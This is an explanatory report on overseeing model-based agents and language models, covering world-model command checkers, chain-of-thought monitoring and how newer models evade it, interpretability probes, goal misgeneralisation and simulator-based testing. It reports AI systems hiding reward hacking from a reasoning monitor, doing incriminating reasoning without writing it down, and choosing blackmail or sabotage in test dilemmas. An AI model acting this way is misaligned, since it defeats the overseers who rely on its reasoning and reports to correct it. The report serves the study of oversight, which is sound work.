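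A separate encoder can recover only what its sensors record. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that latent safety methods generally assume that the latent state contains everything relevant to safety. A kitchen robot with only an ordinary camera can't tell a hot pan from a cold one, however well its developers train the encoder, because it needs a temperature sensor. In the hospital corridor, a second camera on the ceiling could show the person behind the trolley. If a simple rule stopped the robot whenever that camera detected somebody nearby, this part of the check would also no longer need the world model.

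### Checking a software agent's commands

Software agents act through commands and clicks, and a text world model can predict the results in words. The Qwen-AgentWorld paper proposes using its model, a language model trained to simulate digital environments, to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Such a monitor doesn't have to interpret a latent state, but its predictions can be wrong.

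*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model on 700 short, deliberately difficult scripts, 100 in each of seven categories. Both models had to predict what each script would print within 30 seconds and its exit code, a number that normally indicates whether a program succeeded. Imgrund and colleagues then ran every script in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched exactly.

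Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for 91% of the scripts but the printed output for only 48%. Code World Model's figures were 77% and 23%. In the worst category, Qwen-AgentWorld got the output wrong 95% of the time. The scripts in that category depended on conditions outside the script, which the model was not given. A more capable model would have the same problem unless it received that information.

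Both models were also biased towards predicting success, which is the more dangerous direction for a monitor:

| What happened in the sandbox | Scripts | Qwen-AgentWorld: correct exit code | Code World Model: correct exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished normally | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| Ended with an error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |

Only 13 scripts ended with an error, so the figures in that row are rough. The bias is much clearer for the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory. A monitor with this bias would approve many of the commands it is most important to stop.

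The test measures how these models perform under difficult conditions, not how often they would fail in ordinary use. A wrong prediction may also be harmless, such as a file size with one wrong digit. Imgrund and colleagues didn't test a complete agent, and they know of no public one that relies on a text world model. Qwen-AgentWorld did well in one category where language models are often weak, predicting the correct output for 96% of the scripts that contained misleading instructions addressed to the model.

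Developers of software agents can often run a command in a disposable copy of the system and inspect the result, which is better than predicting it. Imgrund and colleagues did much the same to obtain the correct answers. The copy has to match the real system closely, since the same command can have different effects on a different machine. It also has to be isolated from outside systems, because deleting the copy won't recall an email or reverse a payment.

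## Can an agent's plan be read when it is not written in words?

People can often read what a model-based agent plans to do, but not why. If the agent searches explicitly, its developers can print the planned actions because they know where the program stores them, but the situations it predicts may be lists of unlabelled numbers. If the plan forms inside a network, researchers first have to find it, which they have done in networks that play Sokoban and chess. Both games are much simpler than a robot's surroundings.

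### What chain-of-thought monitoring relies on

A language model that reasons before it acts produces text that a monitor can check. For example, a coding agent might write that the tests are too hard to pass and that it will edit them instead. A second language model reading this chain of thought can stop the edit before it happens.

Monitoring a language model's written reasoning works only if the model does the relevant reasoning in text and the text affects what it does. Training must also not have taught the model to hide its reasons. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model for reasoning that revealed cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

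A chain-of-thought monitor doesn't need a complete record of the model's thinking. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires only that whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part appears in a form the monitor can read. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) likewise allows the text to include irrelevant reasoning and to leave out reasoning on harmless tasks. It says monitoring can fail mainly in two ways, if the model doesn't write its reasoning down or if it writes it in a code the monitor can't read.

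The narrower condition makes some discouraging results look less serious. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. But copying a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. The important question is how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and the answer changed a lot in 2026.

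### How well it works on current language models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using some tests from OpenAI and others from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the card, quotes the figures in the third row below.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem it can solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
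| Obeys an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| The same in OpenAI's test, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor that sees only the reasoning, when the model has instructions to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The first row measures how much the model can do without writing out reasoning that can be checked. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. The next two rows measure how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. In one example, OpenAI told the models not to think about a trivia question in their reasoning. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk instead and still answered the question correctly.

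Astra also changed its reasoning without being told to. When OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, it wrote much less, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw its actions caught every attack.

Monitoring worked better on tasks that Astra could not do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had Astra secretly solve maths problems while it worked on software, choosing problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that looked for unrelated mathematics in its reasoning and actions always detected the hidden work. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

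*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* disputes that limit. A model could use its written reasoning for the innocent parts of a harmful task and do the incriminating part without writing it down. The maths test doesn't cover this case, because the monitor in that test was looking for the mathematics itself.

The decline affects more than one model and more than one company. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's November successor evades this kind of monitoring better in some tests. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

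Developers can recover some of the lost information by asking the model follow-up questions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they were also given the model's reasoning about such questions.

### What a planner leaves instead of text

A planner that searches in latent space fails the first condition because it does not reason in text. It multiplies vectors, adds up scores and picks the option with the highest score. It also cannot answer follow-up questions.

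A model-based agent's plan is easier to find than a plan a language model has made without writing it down. The language model's plan may be anywhere in billions of numbers, while the planner's code stores the chosen action sequence in a variable, along with the rejected sequences and their scores. These scores also determine what the agent does, because the code carries out the best-scoring sequence. A language model's written chain of thought is not guaranteed to determine what the model does.

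MuZero's search shows how much such a record can reveal. At each imagined position $s$, the search explores the move $a$ with the highest value of, in simplified form,

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result the search has predicted for the move so far, $P$ is the probability the policy network gave the move before the search began, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose MuZero tries moving left in 40 of 50 simulations and moving right in the other 10. If the predicted results are 0.6 for left and 0.2 for right, it chose left because the predicted result was better. If both are 0.5 and the policy network gave left a probability of 80%, the search followed the network's initial probabilities. Developers can tell these cases apart by reading $Q$ and $P$ in the log.

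Developers can test why an agent chose a plan by running its search again with one thing changed. If a delivery robot plans a route through a ward instead of around it, they can remove the reward for speed, keep the random numbers the same and see whether the route changes. This is more dependable than asking a language model for its reasons, because the result comes from the procedure that made the choice.

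The record has gaps, though. When the small wheeled robot looks three steps ahead, its best plan scores 0.39, all of it from the value function. The log shows that the plan ends in a state the value function rates as good, but not what is good about that state. The record is also far too long for a person to read. SafeDreamer's planner, for example, simulates 500 sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds, or 45,000 steps for every action the agent takes.

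How much people can read depends on the design:

| Design | Where the plan is | What people can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner whose world model has a decoder | In the planner's memory | Actions, scores and pictures of the predicted future | Why the value function rates the last state highly, and anything the decoder gets wrong |
| Planner without a decoder, such as MuZero or Newt | In the planner's memory | Actions and scores | Also what situation each latent state stands for |
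| Network with no explicit planner, such as a trained Dreamer policy | In the network's activity, if it plans at all | Only the action, until researchers decode the activity | Almost everything else |

The last row holds even though many Dreamer agents have a decoder, because a trained Dreamer policy acts without consulting imagined rollouts. Developers can still generate a rollout and watch it, and a monitor can judge whether it looks safe, but the images show what will probably happen, not what led the policy to act.

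### What MuZero's latent states represent

MuZero's latent states are trained only to predict rewards, values and moves. If the colour of the sky never affects the score in a game, nothing in the training requires the states to record it.

In 2024, Jinke He and colleagues tested how well the learned model achieves even this narrower aim by comparing its predictions of various policies' values with the real returns. The predictions were less accurate for policies unlike the ones that had produced the model's training data, which limited how much planning could improve on the agent's existing policy. MuZero still performs well because the $P$ term steers its search toward moves for which the model is more accurate.

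This makes some branches of the agent's search tree more trustworthy than others. The branch that MuZero plans to follow is usually close to its normal behaviour, so the model's predictions there are fairly good. The same model may predict wrongly what would happen if the agent did something unusual, such as stopping halfway, which a safety team might also want to know.

Also in 2024, Hung Guei and colleagues made MuZero's latent states visible by also training it to reconstruct its observations. They did this for 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. The reconstructions were better in the board games than in Atari, and they got worse as the rollouts became longer. The agents still played well because the search could make up for many of the errors.

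A good decision can therefore come from a rollout that looks wrong, which could mislead a monitor that relies on the pictures. Training a network to reconstruct observations also makes it more likely to retain information it might otherwise drop. Safety teams may welcome that effect, but the pictures don't show what a MuZero trained without reconstruction represents.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

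AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so its training did not draw on human ideas about the game. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for such ideas in its network. They used Stockfish, a conventional chess program, to score a large set of positions for concepts such as material, king safety and threats. They then tested whether a linear formula could recover those scores from AlphaZero's internal activity.

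The formula could recover many of the concepts. McGrath and colleagues repeated the test on every layer and at many points in training, starting with the untrained network. The concepts were much easier to recover after training than before it, so the formula was not simply computing them from the position of the pieces.

This method can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to avoid that limit by looking for directions in the network's activity that separated the lines of play AlphaZero's search selected from those it rejected. They kept the directions that were teachable and not typical of human games, then showed example positions to four grandmasters. All four got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that people can learn some of a network's knowledge even when they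 have no name for it.

Both studies showed what the network represents about a position, but neither read the plan itself, which is in the search tree. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for a plan inside the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off the program's search so that only this network chose the moves. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

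They also tested whether this information affected the network's choice by replacing the activity for a single square with activity from a slightly different position. Doing this to the square where the later move would land disrupted the choice of the immediate move far more than doing it to most other squares. The later move thus seems to influence the network's choice of the immediate one. The positions were selected because they required looking ahead, so the result doesn't show how often the network does this in ordinary play.

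### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there, so the game is a good test of planning. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play the game without giving the network a world model or a search procedure. The best-known version passes its internal state through the same three layers three times before every move. Like a planner, it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving.

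In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues used linear probes to find the agent's plan. For every square of the board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. Together, the predictions form a map of the intended route. Control probes trained on the board alone did much worse. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps at the start of a level, the decoded route became more accurate as the network continued to compute.

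The researchers then changed the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route and a longer one, and added the probes' vectors to the network's internal state so that it represented the longer route. The agent then took the longer route far more often than it did with random vectors. This control is important because any large disturbance might make an agent behave oddly, but a random one would rarely send it along a particular route.

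Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues had already trained a similar network in 2024 and shown that probes could predict and control its later moves. They also noticed that it sometimes moved in circles before a difficult decision, which gave it more time to compute, much as extra reasoning tokens do for a language model.

The same group described the mechanism in 2025. Certain channels of the internal state each stand for a direction. If one of these channels is active at a square, the agent will push a box in that direction when the box reaches the square. The network extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a route runs into a wall, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so a different route can replace it. The connections between the channels encode how each move changes a position, so the network had learned part of a world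 model without being designed to have one.

These are the most complete readings of an agent's plan so far, but they were easier in Sokoban than they would be elsewhere. The network's internal state has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew which numbers belonged to which square. Each step in a plan is also one of only four directions. The latent state of an agent like Newt has no such layout, and nobody has a short list of what a robot might intend to do.

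### Linear probes

McGrath's study of AlphaZero and Bush's study of Sokoban both relied on linear probes, which are also a standard tool for language models. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains them with a network of three neurons. A researcher averages the network's activity over many texts about cats and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35), which defines a direction. To test a new text, the researcher multiplies its activity by that direction. Activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) gives 0.67, which suggests a cat, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) gives 0.08. In practice, researchers usually fit the direction $w$ and an offset $b$ to labelled examples:

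$$P(\text{concept} \mid z) = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

This formula does not depend on language, so probes apply unchanged to world-model agents. Latent safety filters already use something similar, safety classifiers that learn from labels to detect failure in a latent state.

Developers of these agents have an advantage over language-model developers in labeling data for probes. A robot simulator records the exact distance between the gripper and a person's hand, so developers can label millions of latent states automatically. A probe for deception in a language model needs examples of deception, and people may disagree about which texts qualify.

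A working probe shows only that the information is present. The network may never use it, which is why the Sokoban interventions matter so much. A probe also can't recover information that is missing. In the maze study by Mootz and colleagues, for example, the planner's latent state mostly left out the block that the ball had to avoid.

Even a probe that reads the internal state correctly may predict the next action poorly. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested this on language-model agents in a text-based household game with added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. Their probe measured activity associated with reward hacking. They ranked the agent's situations by the risk that its next action would be bad and scored each ranking by its average precision. Random guessing would score about 0.53:

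| Information used | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Probe only | 0.549 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.632 |
| Both, with trends over time and details of the situation | 0.693 |

The probe did better on outright cheating. The 20% of situations it scored as riskiest contained 68% of the cheating actions, though there were only 184 such actions in total. The model with the strongest reward-hacking activity did not cheat the most. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that this activity indicates a tendency that leads to cheating only if the situation offers an opportunity.

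A planner would avoid part of this problem because its next action is already in memory, so a monitor doesn't need to predict it. But the probe must not be used in the search. If developers subtract its danger score from the planner's reward, the planner will favour plans whose danger the probe underestimates, just as it favours plans that a reward model scores too highly. Baker's coding model learned to hide its reasons when it was penalised in a similar way.

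### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds what researchers look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to find concepts without being told what they are. It learns a long list of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each vector of activity from a few of them:

$$z \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the $f_i$. If one direction is active only in texts about bridges, researchers label it "bridge".

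This method also needs only vectors, so developers could apply it to a world model now. Labelling the directions would be harder than in a language model, where researchers read the texts that activate each direction. They would have to watch clips instead, and a direction active in 50 clips of a robot turning left near a table could represent the table, the turn or the robot's speed.

Results on language models give little reason to make the effort. According to *God Help Us*, different teams got different maps of the same model, labels that had seemed clear turned out to be vague, and such maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

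A result from October 2026 is more hopeful. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes how Nick Cammarata, of the startup Goodfire, re-examined GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His best-known example comes from an image network, where a neuron that responded to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars turned out to detect pointed shapes. Vision networks are closer to a robot's encoder than language models are, so this approach may well carry over.

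Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that interpretability can give a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might also contribute to a harmful plan when a neuron for socks is active at the same time. The objection applies at least as much to planners, since a dangerous plan can consist entirely of ordinary movements.

### Translating activity into text

The newest tools write down in words what a network's activity represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One, $V$, turns a vector of activity into a description. The other, $R$, has to rebuild the vector from the description alone, and training reduces the error

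$$\lVert z - R(V(z)) \rVert^2$$

A vague description would make the vector hard to rebuild, so training favours informative ones. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but in tests the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut it down, but it refused. Its written reasoning didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but the translated activity did. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the translations showed awareness of a possible test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's own text hardly ever mentioned it in most of them.

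Lindsey reports that by December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had largely given up trying to explain networks completely and had turned to work that could help within 6 to 18 months. Translation into text was proving tractable, and Anthropic already ran monitors based on it, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

This method is the hardest of the three to carry over. $V$ and $R$ both start as copies of the language model under study, so they can already process its activity and write English. A world model can't write, so developers would have to attach a separate language model that has never been trained on vectors of this kind. $V$ and $R$ could then learn a private code during training. If $V$ wrote "purple" whenever the robot was near a wall and $R$ learned to decode it, the reconstruction error would fall, but a person reading the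 text would learn nothing.

The Jacobian lens, a recent tool that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*, has a similar limitation. It uses a linear map at each layer to read out the concepts that a language model represents there, but the readout consists of tokens, which most world models don't have.

FOREWARN is the closest thing to a translator for a robot. It uses a Llama model to describe predicted latent states in words. Wu and colleagues kept these descriptions from becoming a private code by fine-tuning Llama on labelled descriptions for the particular robot and tasks, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed no such labels.

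### Do different systems learn similar representations?

Some researchers expect different systems to represent the world in similar ways, because they all learn about the same world. If that is right, developers could map a robot's latent states onto a language model's activations and use tools built for language models. The private code would be less dangerous, since a state near a wall would already resemble the language model's representation of a wall.

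AlphaZero is good evidence for this view. It never saw a human game, yet its network represented king safety and other concepts that people had worked out independently. However, AlphaZero and human players have the same aim and follow the same rules, and a player who ignores the king's safety loses. The result suggests that systems develop similar concepts when they need the same information to do the same job.

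A robot's world model and a language model are trained for different purposes, so one may represent things that the other doesn't. The planner's encoder in the maze study didn't need to represent the block, although any written description of the scene would have mentioned it. A map between two systems can't supply a concept that one of them lacks, and hazards that are rare in training are among the concepts a world model is most likely to lack.

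FOREWARN doesn't settle the question, because Llama was fine-tuned to interpret the latent states. A better test would be to fit the map using only harmless situations, then check whether it can translate a hazard, such as a person crouching behind a trolley. If it worked for hazards in general, developers could rely on the map in situations they hadn't foreseen. Otherwise, they would need labelled examples of every hazard, and an ordinary probe would work just as well.

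### Language models that reason in vectors

Language models could lose their readable reasoning too. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI used *recurrent depth*, or looped transformers, in part of Astra. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one sends the internal vectors through some of the same layers several times, so it can compute for longer without writing anything. Safety researchers fear that models built this way will do more and more of their reasoning where people can't read it.

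Sources disagree about how much the loops contributed to Astra's results. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to greater capability, not to the architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrence, but argues that capability alone would have raised the maths figure to between 5 and 9 minutes, well short of 30.9. That estimate extrapolates from earlier models, and the training problems the institute warned about could also explain part of the gap.

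A looped language model resembles the Sokoban network, which also runs the same layers several times before it acts and improves its plan on each pass. The methods that worked on the Sokoban network are worth trying on a looped language model. Researchers could decode the plan after every pass, change it, and compare the effect with that of a random change. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* suggests translating recurrent activity back into readable text. That should be easier for a looped language model than for a robot, because the model has learned from human text and a copy of it can serve as the translator.

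## Do behavioural tests and written principles carry over?

Behavioural tests carry over well to model-based agents, because a tester only needs to put the agent in a situation and record what it does. Written principles carry over only indirectly. A planner that can't process text needs a language model to turn the principles into a score, screen its tasks or give it instructions, and each of these methods loses some of the principles' meaning.

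### One training record, two goals

In blackmail tests like the one Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6, a language model reads fictional emails, and testers check whether it threatens an engineer. The method doesn't depend on how the model reaches its decision, so testers could also use it on a robot, for example by rolling a child-sized dummy into its path and checking whether it stops. They wouldn't need to know whether the robot plans by tree search or follows a fixed policy. But because most planners can't read emails, testers would have to design new situations for them.

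A test shows only what the agent did in the test situations, and several goals may explain the same behaviour. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained model-free agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents usually ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles skilfully. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one the designers meant the reward to teach.

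Nothing was wrong with the reward, which the agents received only for touching the coin. Let $J_{\text{coin}}$ be the expected return under that reward, and $J_{\text{end}}$ the expected return under a reward for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, an agent always did both or neither, so for every policy $\pi$

$$J_{\text{coin}}(\pi) = J_{\text{end}}(\pi)$$

More training on such levels can't separate the two goals, and neither can a test that uses them.

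The failure became rarer when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. But developers can use this remedy only if they suspect that the coin's position matters. In another 2022 experiment, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent alongside an expert partner that visited coloured spheres in the right order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed it and received penalties.

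Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in language models. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

A planner can make the CoinRun mistake through its reward model. If that model was trained only on coins at the right-hand end, it may give a high score to the end of the level, and the planner will head there. DROPJ's reward model, which seemed to rely on the colours of the road and the grass, probably failed this way. But a separate reward model makes the mistake easier to find, because developers can give it an imagined state with the coin in the middle of the level and read the score before the agent acts. This test is less informative for a finished Dreamer policy, because its reward predictor shows what the training rewarded, which may differ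 from what the policy learned to pursue.

Rare conflicts between goals take many tests to find. If the intended goal and the learned one conflict in 1% of situations, testers need 299 random situations for a 95% chance of including at least one conflict. Robot experiments commonly use 20 trials, and 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. That takes a long time on a real robot, and such trials are unacceptable if a failure could injure someone.

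### Testing inside a learned simulator

A world model can run these trials faster and without danger. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) did this for a two-armed robot at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 to predict what the robot's four cameras would record if its arms moved in a given way. The robot's policy chose movements from the generated images, Veo generated the next images, and this loop repeated for 8 seconds. People then judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded. The policies did not plan with a world model, but the same procedure would work for an agent that does.

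The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately. They then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most failures. The videos suggested that the robot failed because it reached for objects it knew from training. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana.

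The researchers also used edited images to look for dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot behaved as predicted when the researchers set up these scenes with real props. This confirms that the simulator can reveal real hazards, but doesn't show that it reveals most of them.

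Other teams have compared simulated and real results too. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) covers six policies in 540 real runs. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) uses a physics simulation reconstructed from real objects instead of a purely learned model. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) test learned simulators against conventional ones, which is a weaker check. A correlation of 1 means that predicted and reference success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line:

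| Study | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robot, one policy in different kinds of edited scene | 0.86 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots, six policies | 0.983 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Real robot, three policies on four tasks | 0.602, or 0.885 after training with state supervision |
| *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* | Real robot handling soft objects | At least 0.897 |
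| *PrimeSim* | Conventional simulator, eight policies | 0.99 |
| *DreamTrue* | Conventional simulator, four policies on three tasks | 0.937 (rank correlation) |

The test that produced the 0.983 was easier than it looks, because the simulator received the full sequence of actions for each run, and those actions can reveal the outcome. If a robot goes back for a second grasp, for example, the first one failed. For a new policy with no recorded runs, the simulator has to generate images and let the policy react to them. *RoboWorld* (2026) did this for eight policies in 100 hours on a single high-end chip, and its ranking closely matched a leaderboard of real results.

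A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted failure rates are right. If three robots fail 2%, 4% and 10% of the time but the simulator predicts 1%, 2% and 5%, the correlation is 1. The simulator is good enough for choosing the best robot, but not for deciding whether any of them is safe.

There is also no standard correction, because some simulators underestimate how well policies perform and others overestimate it. Veo's predicted success rates were too low. Those in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly too high, and both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were. A comparison model in *PrimeSim* underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, more than it underrated the others. The comparison models in *DreamTrue* sometimes showed a failed grasp as a success, which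 is the most worrying error for a safety test.

The agent and the test can also share an error. If developers test the small wheeled robot inside the same world model that wrongly lets it roll through a table, the test will not reveal that error. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a test in a simulator counts as evidence only if the simulator is sufficiently independent of the agent and covers the conditions the agent will face. A separately trained simulator may still share the error if it learned from similar recordings. Veo, for instance, learned from scenes similar to those in the policies' training data.

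Current simulators also cannot show some failures. Veo's episodes lasted 8 seconds, so they could not show a robot leaving a stove on for an hour. Veo simulated contact between small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling another.

Agents may also behave differently in a simulation than in reality. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested robots controlled by general-purpose language models. Some models worked smoothly near simulated people but became too cautious near real ones. An agent that deliberately behaved well only during tests would be a much more serious problem.

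### What principles do for a language model

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe as a 20,000-word account of Claude's values and character. In constitutional AI, the basic method, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of a written principle. The results can replace human preferences as training data.

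Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how far such training generalises. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Their main experiments compared several sets of training data on Claude Sonnet 4:

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
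| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model also discussing its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect on their own, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons for the behaviour helped far more. The advice data worked best for its size, although in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The most important step in making this data was having Claude rewrite each answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

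In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of these stories was about blackmail. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when a situation falls outside a model's safety training, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. Much of this probably came from science fiction, and the new documents and stories change those expectations. The researchers also found that training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without improving behaviour much in a broader audit. A model could do well on those dilemmas by learning either a narrow habit or the intended goal, as an agent could on the CoinRun levels.

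They don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. That limitation matters a great deal for a planner, because reward determines most of its behaviour.

### Why a planner can't learn from the same documents

A typical world model takes a latent state and an action as input, so it cannot receive a sentence. Newt takes written instructions, but it learned what they mean only from its control tasks. An instruction such as "never frighten anyone" would have no connection to anything in that training.

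A better text encoder would solve only part of this problem. In a language model, the network that learns from the constitution also chooses the words, so what it learns can change what it does. A rule affects a planner only if it changes the predicted rewards and values or the options the planner may consider. Planners also lack pretrained expectations about how a good AI behaves, which the stories seem to have changed in Claude.

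Developers therefore have to put a language model somewhere between the principles and the planner.

### Turning rules into costs

One option is to use a language model, before the agent runs, to help write a program that detects violations. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, define a plan as safe if every action passes a check and so does the final state:

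$$\text{IsSafe} = \Big(\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} c_{\text{proc}}(a_i, s_{i-1})\Big) \wedge c_{\text{term}}(s_n)$$

A household robot would fail the first check, $c_{\text{proc}}$, if it poured cleaning fluid onto the floor, where somebody could slip. It would fail the second, $c_{\text{term}}$, if it cooked a meal and left the stove on. The researchers tried using language models such as GPT-4 as judges but found them unreliable, so they built tables that link actions and object properties to eight kinds of hazard, including fire, falls and poisoning. These checks ran in a household simulator with named objects and actions. A planner could penalise each failed check, but it would first have to recognise a stove in its latent state.

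Another option is to train a classifier on written examples and use it while the agent acts. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, did this with MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games in which people have labelled choices that involve killing, deception and other harms. They started with model-free agents trained only to score points, then mixed each agent's action probabilities with those suggested by a classifier:

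$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a)$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the agent plays as usual, and at $\alpha = 1$, the classifier makes every choice. The researchers also tested an earlier method that penalises harmful choices during training:

| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 162 |
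| The same, steered with $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 |
| The same, steered with $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 95 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |

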